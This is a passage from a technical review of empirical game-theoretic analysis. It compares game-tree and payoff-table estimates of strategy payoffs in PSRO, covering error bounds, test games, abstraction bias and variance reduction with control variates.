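and, with probability at least 1 − δ, every payoff estimate from each model is within that model's bound. Here c is a count of profiles. For a given leaf, it is the number of profiles whose runs take the first branch on the path from the root to that leaf. Konicki and colleagues note that c can be as small as 1 and as large as roughly the number of strategies one player has.

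Taken literally, the theorem guarantees very little. Payoffs are bounded, so the errors are too, and anyone can choose a bound for the tree that exceeds any possible error and a bound for the table that is √c times larger. Both bounds hold whatever the runs contain. The ratio between two upper bounds may also differ from the ratio between the actual errors. The theorem is informative only if the argument behind it yields bounds that shrink at the stated rate.

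That argument depends on how the error of an average shrinks with sample size. By Hoeffding's inequality, a table cell averaged over m runs has an error of at most w × √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) with probability at least 1 − δ, where w is the width of the payoff range. A leaf in the tree collects payoffs from several profiles. If c profiles each supply m payoffs, the leaf's average covers cm payoffs, and the bound shrinks by a factor of √c to w × √(ln(2/δ)/(2cm)). The tree estimate is a weighted average of leaf estimates with weights that sum to 1, so it is accurate to within the smaller bound if every leaf is. The union bound then extends the result to all payoffs at once.

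The theorem's argument fails in GAME1 because it overcounts the payoffs at each leaf. The first branch from the root is Player 1's action, so c counts all K² profiles with that action. Only the K profiles that also have the right reply can reach a given leaf, and only in runs where the right event occurs. For the leaf (3,A,4), with K = 10, m = 500 and p = 0.5, the theorem's count would imply 50,000 payoffs, but about 2,500 runs end there. Noise at the leaves therefore shrinks by a factor of √K, or 3.2, rather than √c = K = 10. The mismatch is worse in a game that opens with a chance event. Over enough runs, every profile takes every first branch, so c counts all profiles, including those that never reach the leaf.

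The proof also ignores error in the chance probabilities. Its bound covers noise at the leaves but not the spread caused by chance, even though the tree estimate weights the leaves by estimated probabilities. If the estimated probability of A is off by 0.02 and the leaf payoffs differ by 2, the estimated payoff is off by 0.04, even if the analyst knows the leaf payoffs exactly. The omission is large, since the choice between A and B accounted for 95% of the variance of a run in the earlier GAME1 example with leaf payoffs of 4 and 1.

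The 1/√c rate is correct for the error from chance, which the proof omits. All K² profiles with the same action pass the same chance event, so this error falls by a factor of K. When most of the error comes from chance, the theorem's ratio is therefore close to the truth. With K = 5, it predicts a fivefold improvement, and the direct calculation gave 4.3. The ratio greatly overstates the improvement when most of the error comes from noise at the leaves.

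Pooling still reduces payoff error, and the main consequence is still a tighter limit on regret. But the single count c can't describe the error, because the noise at a leaf depends on how many runs end there, while the error in a chance probability depends on how many runs reach that chance event. An analyst can read both numbers from the run records and doesn't need c.

### Bounding the error from chance

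A complete guarantee for the tree has to cover leaf payoffs and chance probabilities together. One way is to correct the estimate in two stages. Replacing the estimated leaf payoffs with the true ones changes the weighted average by no more than the largest leaf error. Replacing the estimated probabilities with the true ones then changes it by whatever error chance has caused. So

error of the tree estimate ≤ largest leaf error + error from the chance probabilities

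The first term follows from the Hoeffding argument, with the actual number of runs at each leaf in place of cm. It can overstate the error when some leaves are rarely reached. With K = 10 and m = 500, a leaf that follows an event of probability 0.01 is reached in about 50 runs, and its average payoff has a standard error of 0.045. But the leaf has a weight of only 0.01 in the profile's payoff, so this adds less than 0.001 to the error there.

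For the second term, Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games*, calculate how often an analyst must sample each chance event so that every profile's payoff is within ε of the truth. They treat leaf payoffs as exact. With payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, a tree of N nodes and an accepted risk δ, the requirement is

samples at an event ≥ q × D² × ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²)

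Here q is the estimated probability that earlier chance events lead to this one, assuming the players steer towards it. D is the largest number of leaves that chance can lead to once all players' moves are fixed. GAME1 has no earlier events, so q = 1, and each profile can end at two leaves, so D = 2. For its tree of 231 nodes, the formula gives about 46,000 samples at each chance event for a precision of 2% of the payoff scale at 95% confidence. With 500 runs for each of the 1,000 profiles, 50,000 runs pass through each event, which is enough. The 500 runs of a single profile would guarantee a precision of only about 19%.

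The earlier limit on regret, 2ε + γ, then applies to the tree as well, with chance as the only source of error.

The sampling requirement has two practical drawbacks. It assumes that the analyst can sample any event in the tree directly, and that the tree and the number of samples are fixed in advance. Most simulators can only play from the start, and PSRO adds to the tree as it goes. Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games*, remove both restrictions. After t runs in total, they allow the payoff at each chance event an error in either direction of

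(spread of possible payoffs after the event) × √{[k × ln 2 + ln(t² × C × n)] / (2v)}

where k is the number of possible outcomes, v is the number of runs that have reached the event, C is the number of chance events found so far and n is the number of players. The resulting limits hold for every profile at once with probability at least 1 − 2/t², even if the analyst has used earlier results to decide what to simulate next. In GAME1, with 500,000 runs in all and 50,000 at each event, the allowance is about 0.09 on a payoff scale from 0 to 5. Without pooling, an event would have 500 runs and an allowance of about 0.9.

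The factor for the spread of payoffs makes the guarantee more useful in large trees, where deep events usually have few runs. An event that follows Player 2's reply, for example, pools only the runs that share Player 1's action, the first event and that reply. An event with few runs can still add little error if it comes near the end of the game, when the remaining possible payoffs vary little.

Zhang and Sandholm also point out that the analyst can sometimes use knowledge of the game instead of sampling. If the analyst knows a chance event's probabilities exactly, as with a shuffled deck of cards, that event adds no error. In the GAME1 calculation with K = 5, knowing p would cut the tree's standard error from 0.011 to 0.006. The draw of valuations in the sequential auctions of Wellman and colleagues can be treated the same way, because the analyst chooses its distribution.

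If two chance events are known to have the same probabilities, the analyst can merge their samples. Konicki and colleagues' second test game, GAME2, adds another chance event after Player 2's reply, and its probabilities depend on the first event and the reply but not on Player 1's action. The basic estimator counts that event separately for each of Player 1's ten actions. An analyst who knew that Player 1's action doesn't affect the probabilities could combine the ten counts, which would give about ten times as many runs for estimating each one. But merging events whose probabilities differ puts an error in the model that more runs won't remove.

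## Tests of tree and table in three small games

The calculations so far suggest that a game tree should give better payoff estimates when payoffs depend heavily on chance events that many profiles share. Konicki and colleagues tested this in GAME1 and two larger games. All three games are small enough to write out in full, so the researchers knew every profile's true payoff and could measure each model's error directly.

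### The games and the procedure

For GAME1, Konicki and colleagues drew the probability of A after each of Player 1's actions uniformly between 0 and 1. They drew each leaf payoff at random from the multiples of 0.25 between 0 and 5, inclusive.

GAME2 extends GAME1. After Player 2's reply, a second chance event produces C or D, and Player 1 then picks one of ten further actions. When making this choice, Player 1 knows its own first action and whether C or D occurred, but does not know the first event or Player 2's reply. Player 1 therefore has 21 information sets, one for its first move and two for each of its ten first actions. A full payoff table would need 100,000 cells, because Player 1 has 1,000 plans (a first action, a reply to C and a reply to D) and Player 2 has 100. Leaf payoffs range from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1.

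GAME3 has three rounds. Each begins with a chance event that both players see. Player 1 then picks an action, and Player 2 picks one without seeing Player 1's choice. Player 2 learns that choice before the next round. The first round has four possible events and four actions for each player. No event can occur twice and no player can repeat an action, so three events and three actions per player remain in the second round, and two of each in the third. The first round has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible outcomes and the second has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which gives each player 4 + 64 × 3 + 64 × 27 × 2 = 3,652 information sets.

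| | GAME1 | GAME2 | GAME3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves in the full tree | 200 | 4,000 | 13,824 |
| Information sets, Player 1 / Player 2 | 1 / 2 | 21 / 2 | 3,652 / 3,652 |
| Chance events in each run | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Chance events in the trees tested | the only one | the first; both | the first; the first two; all three |
| Best responses | exact | exact | approximate |

In every game, the simulator added normally distributed noise to the leaf payoffs, with a variance of 0.1 (a standard deviation of about 0.32). To test a less detailed tree, Konicki and colleagues had the simulator report fewer of the chance events. They expected a GAME3 tree with only the second or third chance event to do about as well as one with only the first, but they did not test this.

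They ran the PSRO loop 25 times for each model. Each run started from a single randomly chosen strategy profile, and the table and the tree used the same starting profiles. For GAME3 they trained the best responses by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action at each information set.

### Payoff errors

After each iteration, Konicki and colleagues calculated the absolute difference between the estimated and true payoff of every profile in the current empirical game, and averaged these differences over profiles, players and the 25 repetitions. The tree had a lower error than the table in all three games. Including a single chance event greatly reduced the error, and including more reduced it further. The researchers plot these results as curves and give no error values in the text.

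The way they drew the payoffs favours the tree. Because each leaf's payoff is independent of the others, the leaves that a profile can reach often pay very different amounts, and chance dominates the variance of a run. The size of this effect follows from the distributions (the calculation is not in the paper). GAME1's leaf payoffs have a variance of 2.29. When p is uniform between 0 and 1, p² + (1 − p)² averages 2/3, so for a randomly chosen profile chance contributes an average of

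2.29 × (1 − 2/3) = 0.76

to the variance of a run, compared with 0.10 from noise. Chance therefore accounts for 88% of the total. In GAME2, the leaf payoffs have a variance of 8.5 and each profile can reach four leaves. Chance contributes 8.5 × (1 − 4/9) = 4.72, or 98% of the total. The shares are probably somewhat lower for the profiles that PSRO finds, because a player with a good reply to each event earns a high payoff whichever one occurs.

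The same approach shows why one event helps and a second helps more. In GAME2, the first event contributes about 1.89 to the variance and the second about 2.83. Suppose that, for one of Player 1's first actions, the empirical game contains three replies to each of A, B, C and D. That makes 81 profiles, each with m runs. The variance of a typical payoff estimate, multiplied by m, is then:

| Model | From noise | From the second event | From the first event | Total | Standard error relative to the table's |
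|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff table | 0.10 | 2.83 | 1.89 | 4.82 | 1 |
| Tree with the first event | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Tree with both events | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

In the tree with only the first event, Player 1's second move is a choice among pairs of replies, such as "2 after C, 5 after D". The second event's outcome, C or D, adds noise at the leaves. Three profiles share each leaf, which cuts the variance from this noise to a third. The tree with both events pools counts of C and D over the 27 profiles that can reach the same second event. Leaving out the second event causes no lasting error here, because each pair of replies has its own branch.

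In GAME3, the table's error grew as the loop added strategies, while the tree's error settled quickly. Konicki and colleagues attribute the tree's behaviour to the small number of actions at each information set. Q-learning also returned a reply for every information set that the current profile could reach, so the tree stopped growing after a few iterations.

### Two descriptions of the budget

The table's growing error in GAME3 is relevant to an inconsistency in the paper about how runs are allocated. In their general description of the experiments, Konicki and colleagues say that all profiles share a total of 500 runs per iteration in GAME1 and GAME2, and 5,000 in GAME3. But when describing the payoff tests, they say that each profile gets 500 runs, and the appendix also counts runs per profile.

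If each iteration adds one strategy per player, the fifth expands the table from 5 × 5 to 6 × 6, adding 11 cells. Dividing a total of 500 runs among the new cells gives each about 45 runs, and a typical GAME1 payoff estimate then has a standard error of 0.14. With 500 runs per cell, the standard error is 0.04.

With a fixed number of runs per profile, the table's average error should stay roughly constant as the table grows, unless later profiles have more variable payoffs. With a fixed total number of runs, the error should rise. The GAME3 result fits a fixed total better, at least for that game. In their 2025 follow-up, Konicki and colleagues state explicitly that each iteration has the same total, divided equally among the new profiles.

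If the budget was 500 runs per profile, the tree may also have had more data than the table. A tree can combine a new reply to A with an old reply to B, and in the paper's worked illustration of an update, the simulator plays these combinations too. After three iterations that each add one reply at every information set of GAME1, the table has 4 × 4 = 16 profiles and the tree has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. At 500 runs per profile, the table gets 8,000 runs and the tree gets 32,000. The earlier GAME1 calculations showed that pooling reduces error under either description of the budget, so the tree has an advantage in both cases, but the size of that advantage in these tests depends on which description is correct.

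### Regret of the computed equilibria

In the second set of tests, Konicki and colleagues computed the regret of each iteration's equilibrium in the true game. On average, the tree version ended with regret at least as low as the table version's. It also reached that level in fewer iterations, especially in GAME2 and GAME3 when the tree included more chance events. Tests of GAME1 with budgets of 100 and 200 runs gave the same result.

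A better model can lower the final regret in GAME1 and GAME2 by only a limited amount. Best responses in these games are exact, so once the loop finishes with an exact equilibrium, the only remaining source of regret is payoff error. The model can still affect the number of iterations needed, because it determines which profile the next best responses are trained against.

In GAME1, the table's regret fluctuated sharply in the early iterations, and the two models' error bands overlapped. Konicki and colleagues suggest that regret sometimes rose because the model still lacked important best responses, much as in the earlier four-strategy game, where regret rose from 3 to 5 before falling to zero. They ran a t-test at each iteration, with the null hypothesis that the tree's regret is at least as large as the table's, and report that the tree's improvement was statistically significant.

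That cannot be true at the usual 5% level for the iterations where the bands overlap. Each band extends one standard error either side of the mean, so when two bands overlap, the means differ by less than the sum of the two standard errors. The t-statistic is then below √2, and with 25 repetitions per model the one-sided p-value is above 0.08. The tests also aren't independent, since each iteration builds on the previous one, and they cover only GAME1.

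A paired test might have detected more, because both models started from the same 25 profiles. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* uses paired differences over 16 repetitions to compare ways of filling a payoff table. In one game, its estimator reached an average regret of 0.024, while complete re-estimation reached 0.036 with three times as many runs. The estimator did better in 13 of the 16 repetitions, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.057). Konicki and colleagues' later study applies one permutation test to the area under the regret curve instead of testing each iteration separately, but it uses that test to compare equilibrium solvers rather than tree and table.

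The regret results also don't isolate the effect of better payoff estimates. The tree changes the estimates, but it also lets players recombine replies from different strategies, which may speed up the search by itself. A tree restricted to the same complete strategies as the table would separate the two effects, but Konicki and colleagues report no such test. In GAME3 they also solved the table exactly but the tree only approximately, using counterfactual regret minimization, which repeatedly adjusts each player's choices towards actions that would have done better. Regret is measured against a best response, so if they also used Q-learning to find that response, the GAME3 figures may understate the true regret of both models.

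Including more chance events in the tree does not always lower regret. The 2025 study by Konicki and colleagues includes GenGoof, a close relative of GAME3 in which the players keep all four actions in every round. Trees with the first event or the first two tended to do better than trees with all three. The researchers think the likely cause is a limit on how many information sets could receive new strategies in each iteration. The loop could add a whole trained strategy at one information set where the tree left out a round's chance event, but only a single action where the tree included it, so the same limit allowed less progress.

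### Computing time

Fewer iterations did not always mean less time. In GAME1, each repetition took less than a minute on a laptop with either model. The larger games ran on one core of a computing cluster. In GAME2, Konicki and colleagues report that the table version finished within six minutes, while the tree version took three minutes to five hours, depending on the solver. The exact solver probably caused the longest runs, since they warn that it can become impractical on medium or large trees. In GAME3, where they used the approximate solver for the tree, the tree version took at most an hour and the table version took 4 to 90 minutes. In their later bargaining tests, the table version was slower.

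How much five hours of solving matters depends on how long the game takes to simulate. GAME2 takes almost no time to simulate, so solving takes up most of the total time. In the supply-chain game, where one run took seven hours, five hours of solving would take less time than a single extra run.

### How far the results carry over

Konicki and colleagues supplied the correct order of moves and events, so these tests measure what pooling can achieve with the right tree. The results don't reflect errors an analyst could make by misreading a log or wrongly merging events.

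The experiments compare the tree only with a table of plain averages, which don't account for the chance events that occurred in the simulations. An analyst who knows those events can also use them to correct a table's averages, so part of the tree's advantage may come from using this information rather than from the tree itself.

All three games have chance events, and in GAME1 and GAME2 those events account for most of the payoff variance. None of the tests covers a game where noise at the leaves or the players' own randomizing contributes more variance than chance events do. The independent leaf payoffs are also unusual. In an auction, a slightly higher valuation usually changes a bidder's profit only slightly, so nearby chance outcomes have similar payoffs, which leaves less variance for a tree to remove.

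The 25 repetitions may also be weak evidence of how the results vary between games. Konicki and colleagues describe them as 25 starting profiles but do not say how many sets of random payoffs they drew. If each game had only one set, the error bands show how much the results depend on the starting profile, and a different set could give a larger or smaller gap.

The tests measure the average payoff error, but the 2ε guarantee depends on the largest error. A tree can have a low average error and still estimate a rarely visited leaf badly. If a profile reaches that leaf often but has been simulated only a few times, the solver may choose that profile because its payoff is overestimated.

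## What a simplified tree leaves out, and the error this can add

The three test games have at most 13,824 leaves, and realistic games are far larger. *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games* (Kroer and Sandholm, 2014) puts the number of information sets in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em at 10^161. Even a modest negotiation is too big to write out. In BARGAIN, a game used in Konicki and colleagues' 2025 study, two players divide five to seven items of three types. They take up to ten turns between them, and with each offer a player may reveal whether its outside offer (what it receives if talks fail) is high or low. With two items of the first type, two of the second and one of the third, there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 ways to divide them. The choice to reveal doubles that to 36 possible offers per turn, which gives 36^10, or about 3.7 × 10^15, sequences of ten offers. The players'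 private valuations multiply the number further, and free-text messages would make it practically unlimited.

A full tree takes too many simulation runs as well as too much memory. Konicki and colleagues budgeted 100 runs per iteration for BARGAIN, and a full tree would spread those over so many leaves that few would collect enough payoffs to average. The analyst therefore has to leave details out, and how they do so determines whether the estimates stay unbiased.

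### Dropping chance events

Coarsen, an algorithm from the 2022 paper by Konicki and colleagues, removes chosen chance events from a tree, starting with the one furthest from the root. For each event, it merges the information sets that follow the outcomes. The player who moves there no longer sees the outcome in the tree, so each action becomes a tuple with one entry per outcome, such as "4 after A, 9 after B". Merging requires that the same player move next after every outcome.

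In GAME1, this leaves Player 2 with one information set and 100 pairs of replies. The tree has 10 × 100 = 1,000 leaves, one for each cell of the payoff table. A payoff table is therefore the extreme case of a coarsened tree, with every chance event dropped.

Dropping an event makes the tree shorter but can also make it wider. The full GAME2 tree has 4,000 leaves. Without the second event, Player 1's last move becomes a choice among 100 pairs of actions, with one action for each outcome of the event, and the tree has 10 × 2 × 10 × 100 = 20,000 leaves. An event with four outcomes, each with four possible replies, would turn a choice among four actions into a choice among 4^4 = 256 tuples. Coarsen can split the choice of a tuple into a series of smaller choices, which limits the branches at each node but leaves the number of leaves unchanged.

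Konicki and colleagues use Coarsen to define what a smaller tree means. They don't expect anyone to run it on a large game, because it needs the full tree as its input. In practice, the simulator reports fewer events, as in the earlier tests.

### Letting an edge stand for a whole policy

Tuples become unmanageable when the hidden information is a set of valuations and a history of offers. For such games, Konicki and colleagues let each edge of the tree stand for a learned policy, a neural network that maps everything the player has observed to an action. An edge might be labelled "policy 3", but the tree doesn't record what policy 3 does in each situation.

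A function φ maps a player's information state in the simulator, which is the full record of what that player has seen and done, to one of the player's information sets in the tree. Many information states usually map to the same information set. In BARGAIN, the tree records whether each outside offer is high or low, which policies the players use and whether they reveal their signals. It leaves out the valuations and the proposed divisions.

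To simulate a strategy from the tree, the analyst follows the edges and runs each chosen policy in the simulator, where it still observes all the details. The player keeps using a policy until it next reaches an information set where it has to choose. If the tree ends before the negotiation does, the player continues with its last policy.

The labels on the tree's edges record how a run was produced, and players shouldn't be able to see each other's labels. Konicki and colleagues require in their 2022 paper that players in the tree distinguish no more than they could in the true game. But in the worked illustration of the 2025 method, Player 2's information sets carry the label of Player 1's policy, while a real negotiator sees only the offer. If two policies make the same offer and the tree lets Player 2 tell them apart, the tree's equilibrium may depend on Player 2 reacting differently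 to each policy, which is impossible in the true game.

### When pooling stays unbiased

A leaf in a simplified tree covers many different simulator histories. Let d stand for the details the tree omits, such as the exact offers, and u(t,d) for the expected payoff at leaf t when the details are d. Runs of a strategy profile σ that end at t then have an average payoff of

sum over d of (probability of d, given t and σ) × u(t,d)

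If those probabilities are the same for every profile the analyst runs, all the runs at t have the same expected payoff and the analyst can safely pool them. If the probabilities depend on the profile, the pooled average mixes different expected payoffs and may be wrong for every profile. The earlier proof that tree estimates are unbiased assumes that each leaf has one true payoff, so it doesn't cover this case. The same condition must hold for the chance events that the tree keeps, because their frequencies may also depend on omitted details.

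Naming the policy on every edge satisfies the condition. Take any complete simulator history h that ends at leaf t. Under profile σ,

probability of h = (chance probabilities along h) × (probabilities that the named policies take the actions in h) × (probabilities that σ picks the edges leading to t)

The last factor is the same for every history that ends at t, since they all follow the same edges. The probability of h given t is the probability of h divided by the total probability of t. Both contain this factor, so it cancels, and the result depends only on chance and on the policies named along the path. Coarsen's tuples work for the same reason, because each tuple specifies what the player will do after every dropped outcome.

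The cancellation requires strategies to pick edges using only what the tree shows. The dependence on σ would return if a strategy switched policies after seeing an exact offer, or if someone retrained a network but kept its old label.

Runs of different lengths can also cause error. In the 2025 method, if one run stops at a point where another continues, the analyst may average both payoffs at one leaf. Suppose half of all negotiations end with a deal on Player 2's first turn, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 4. The rest continue under Player 1's new policy and give Player 1 a payoff of 2, so the new policy's true value is 3. Early deals look the same under a second profile, in which Player 1 would have kept its old policy. If the analyst adds those deals to the new policy's leaf, there are two early deals for every longer run, and the average rises to (4 + 4 + 2)/3 = 3.33. The analyst can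 avoid this by filing each run under the policies its profile specified, including any that the run ended too soon to use.

### Merging two offers

Now suppose the analyst labels edges by what the players appear to do instead of by their policies. Two players divide 10, and the tree merges offers of 2 and 4 into one action, "low offer". One proposer strategy always offers 2 and the other always offers 4. The receiver accepts either offer, and the analyst runs the two strategies equally often.

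| Proposer's strategy | Receiver's true payoff | Table, after many runs | Tree, after many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always offer 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Always offer 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

All the runs end at the same leaf, where the receiver's payoffs average 3. Both estimates stay off by 1 however many runs the analyst adds, so this is an example of the lasting model error described earlier.

The value of 3 also depends on how the analyst divided the runs between the two offers. If the lower offer had three times as many runs as the higher one, the leaf's average would be 2.5. In PSRO, that division changes as new strategies are added, so the estimate can change even though the game hasn't.

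The error also affects the equilibrium. The proposer keeps 8 after offering 2 and 6 after offering 4, but the tree gives 7 for both strategies. If both players get nothing when an offer is rejected, offering 4 and having it accepted is an equilibrium of the tree. Its true regret is 8 − 6 = 2, because the proposer could have offered 2. The payoff error ε is 1, so this regret equals the earlier bound of 2ε.

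Using separate edges for the two strategies would remove the error, but their runs would then no longer share a leaf. Merging the offers would have caused no error if both strategies had offered 2 or 4 with equal probability, because "low offer" would then have contained the same mix for both.

### How much bias is worth accepting

A biased estimate can still be closer to the truth than an unbiased one when there are few runs. Let v be the variance of one run, m the number of runs per profile, b the bias that merging adds to a profile's payoff, and g the factor by which pooling reduces the variance. The expected squared errors are

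table: v/m

tree: b² + v/(g × m)

The two are equal at

m* = v × (1 − 1/g) / b²

and with more runs than that, the table is more accurate. In the merged-offers example, b = 1 and g = 2. If payoffs also vary for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 3, then v = 9 and m* = 4.5. The table is ahead from the fifth run.

Pooling usually does more than double the data, and most biases are smaller. The earlier GAME1 calculation with K = 5 had v = 1.1, and the tree reduced this to 0.06. If merging some further detail added a bias without changing either variance, the table would overtake the tree at these points:

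| Bias in the profile's payoff | Runs per profile at which the table overtakes |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26 |
| 0.1 | 104 |
| 0.05 | 416 |
| 0.01 | 10,400 |

The analyst can compare the suspected bias with the table's standard error. If the bias is larger, the table is more accurate, however much data the tree pools. With 500 runs, the table's standard error was 0.047, and the tree could have a bias of up to 0.046 and still be at least as accurate. When runs are as slow as in the supply-chain game, an analyst may never do enough of them for a bias of 0.05 to matter. A bias at a rarely reached leaf, like sampling error there, has little effect on the profile's estimated payoff.

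Merging more actions quickly adds more error than it removes. Suppose the tree also put offers of 0 and 6 under the same label, with all four strategies run equally often. The leaf's average would still be 3, but the average squared bias would rise from 1 to (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5. With v = 9 and 50 runs per profile, the contribution from noise would fall only from 0.09 to 0.045. The first merge already removed half of the noise, so later merges have less to remove, while the payoffs under the label become more spread out.

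### What theory guarantees about the equilibrium

If the analyst knows the largest bias and the largest sampling error, their sum can serve as ε in the earlier limit on regret. Researchers who study game abstraction try to calculate the loss directly from the differences between merged positions, but they mostly assume that the full game is known, as in poker. Sandholm and Singh's *Lossy Stochastic Game Abstraction with Bounds* bounds this loss using errors in rewards and transition probabilities for stochastic games, which move between states partly at random.

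Kroer and Sandholm did the same for game trees in which merging can make players forget things they once knew. They match each leaf below one merged information set with a leaf below the other and measure three differences:

- Reward error is the difference between the payoffs at matched leaves.
- Transition error is the difference between the chance probabilities of reaching those leaves from the merged positions, multiplied by the payoffs at stake.
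- Distribution error is the difference in how likely the player is to be at each position within its information set, again multiplied by the payoffs.

An exact equilibrium of the simplified game then has a regret in the full game of at most

sum over the player's successive decisions of [2 × (reward error + transition error) + distribution error]

where each error is weighted by the probability of reaching the position. If a player makes two decisions per run, and the only error is a payoff difference of 0.5 at all matched leaves, the limit is 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. The weighting makes the measure more discriminating. A pair of aces and a pair of kings lead to different winners against at least one opposing hand, and so do aces and twos. A measure based on the worst case would rate the two pairings as equally dissimilar. Weighted by probability, aces are much closer to kings. In tests on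 a small poker game played with dice, the limit ranged from about the size of the actual regret to a hundred times as large.

The limit applies only if matched leaves have the same sequence of moves by the other players, apart from moves that can't affect where the player is within its information set. *A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds* (Kroer and Sandholm, 2018) gives an example that breaks this condition. Chance picks the left or right half of a tree, Player 1 picks one of two actions, and Player 2 then decides whether Player 1 receives v or nothing. Tiny differences in Player 2's payoffs lead it to reward one action on the left and the other on the right. In the full game, Player 1 sees which half it is in and earns v. If the abstraction merges the two halves, Player 1 has to act the same way in both and earns v/2 on average. The loss is large even though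 the payoffs at matched leaves are almost identical.

This error has a similar cause to the merged-offers error. In both cases, similar payoffs or labels make it easy to miss that a player behaves differently in the positions being merged. With policy edges, Player 1's loss lasts only until training finds a policy that sees left and right in the simulator and responds to each. That policy takes up only one edge in the tree.

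The 2018 paper also breaks the error down exactly and gives the first limits on it for approximate equilibria, for any number of players. But the exact breakdown depends on the strategies being evaluated, including a player's best response in the full game, so the analyst can't use it to decide in advance what to merge. Kroer and Sandholm's *Discretization of Continuous Action Spaces in Extensive-Form Games* covers replacing a continuous range of actions, such as bids of any size, with a few discrete ones.

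Finding the best merge is hard even with complete knowledge of the game. Kroer and Sandholm's 2014 paper proves that deciding whether a simplified game of a given size can keep the error within a given limit is NP-complete, even with one player and a tree of height two. No known algorithm solves every case of this problem efficiently.

### More detail can make the equilibrium worse

A more detailed tree does not always give a better equilibrium, even when all its payoffs are exact. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) showed this in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, using Leduc hold'em, a poker game with two jacks, two queens and two kings, in which each player gets a private card and a shared card appears later. They measured exploitability, the amount an opponent with a perfect response can win beyond the value of the game, in thousandths of a small bet per hand.

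The first player's equilibrium strategy had an exploitability of 272.2 when neither player could distinguish a jack from a queen as its private card, and 359.9 when both could distinguish all three cards. Both versions of the game recorded only whether the shared card matched the private card. Even the least exploitable equilibrium strategy in the more detailed game had an exploitability of 357.7.

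A simpler example from the same paper shows how this can happen. In the simplified game, the row player has only action B, the column player has only action c, and the row player earns 5. Adding action A lets the row player earn 8 against c, so A becomes the equilibrium choice. But in the full game, the column player also has action d, and A earns nothing against it. Adding A lets the row player exploit a weakness that only the simplified opponent has.

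Waugh and colleagues prove that in two-player zero-sum games, adding detail to a player's simplified game cannot make its strategy more exploitable if the opponent keeps all its options and information. Against such an opponent in Leduc hold'em, the first player's exploitability fell from 219.3 with no knowledge of its private card to 69.0 when it could recognize kings, and to 55.2 when it could distinguish all three ranks. *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (2025) proves a similar result for a formal model of such card games, also without simplifying the opponent's strategies. When both sides are simplified, finer versions still tend to do better, as *KrwEmd* (2025) notes, but this is not guaranteed.

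One response is to keep refining the simplified game. *Automated Construction of Bounded-Loss Imperfect-Recall Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* (2018) describes methods that start with a coarse game and add detail until the solution converges to an equilibrium of the full game. PSRO does something similar when it adds best responses trained in the full simulator, since a player that can exploit the current equilibrium shows what the tree leaves out.

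### Testing a merge on held-out runs

An analyst with only a simulator can't calculate the three errors but can check a merge against data. Jordan and Wellman (2009) propose building several game models from the same simulation data and choosing among them by generalization risk, the risk of selecting the wrong empirical model. A simple way to apply this idea is to set aside some runs while building the models, then compare the models on those runs.

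The comparison has to be made separately for each profile. In the merged-offers example, the leaf's average payoff would be about 3 in both the original and the held-out runs, so comparing only those averages would make the merge look fine. Separating the held-out runs by profile gives average payoffs of about 2 and 4. With a standard deviation of 3 and 50 held-out runs per strategy, the difference of 2 has a standard error of 3 × √(2/50) = 0.6, so it would be easy to detect.

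A statistically significant difference doesn't by itself mean that the table is better, because a small bias may be worth accepting. To compare the models directly, the analyst can use each one's payoff estimate for a profile to predict the profile's held-out payoffs. If the true payoff is U and a model's estimate is û, the expected squared prediction error is

v + (û − U)²

The noise v is the same for every model, so the difference between two models' average prediction errors estimates the difference between their squared payoff errors.

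This test needs many runs if the analyst looks at only one profile. If the table has the right payoff and the tree is off by b, the tree's expected disadvantage is b², and with n held-out runs the standard error of the measured disadvantage is 2b × √(v/n). The expected disadvantage reaches two standard errors when n is 16v/b², which is 144 runs for the merged offers and 14,400 for a bias of 0.1 with the same noise. This n is also at least 16 times m*, so data from one profile isn't enough to settle a close decision. Adding up the results over many profiles makes the test much more sensitive, since a merge usually affects many cells.

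The analyst can also hold out whole profiles to check the tree's estimates for strategy combinations missing from its data. An analyst who tries many merges should reserve a final set of runs to test the chosen one, because the best score among many is partly due to luck.

Prediction error doesn't measure how much opponents could exploit the merge. Li and Huang (2026) test this directly in *Abstraction Agent*. They have a language model read a game's rules, propose strategic features and score each private hand on them, and then group hands with similar scores. To judge the groups, they solve the simplified game and compute an exact best response to the solution in the full game. In two late-stage hold'em positions, the method reduced exploitability by up to 62% compared with grouping hands by expected strength. An exact best response is impractical to compute for most simulators. A trained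 best response gives only a lower limit on regret, so it can reveal a bad merge, but finding little regret doesn't prove that the merge is good.

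## Reducing payoff error while keeping the table

Konicki and colleagues compared their game tree with a table of plain averages, but an analyst who keeps a payoff table can still use the recorded events. Statisticians and poker researchers have several methods for estimating payoffs more accurately from the same number of runs.

### Correcting for luck

A run's payoff depends partly on luck, and the analyst can often measure some of that luck and subtract it. This is the method of control variates. Let Y be the payoff in one run, and let W be another quantity from the same run whose true mean ω the analyst knows. Then

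corrected payoff = Y − c × (W − ω)

for some constant c. The difference W − ω averages zero, so the correction leaves the expected payoff unchanged for any c fixed in advance. The variance becomes

Var(Y) + c² × Var(W) − 2c × Cov(Y, W)

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives the best constant, c = Cov(Y, W) / Var(W). Substituting it back leaves a variance of

(1 − ρ²) × Var(Y)

where ρ is the correlation between Y and W. A correlation of 0.7 therefore halves the number of runs needed, while a correlation of 0.3 saves only 9%.

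In the supply-chain game with seven-hour runs, W was consumer demand. The researchers fitted a straight line to payoffs as a function of demand and combined it with the known distribution of demand. Wellman and colleagues report that this cut the necessary simulation by up to 50%. For the sequential auctions, they suggest using the valuations as W, because a bidder tends to earn more when its own valuations are high and less when its rivals' are.

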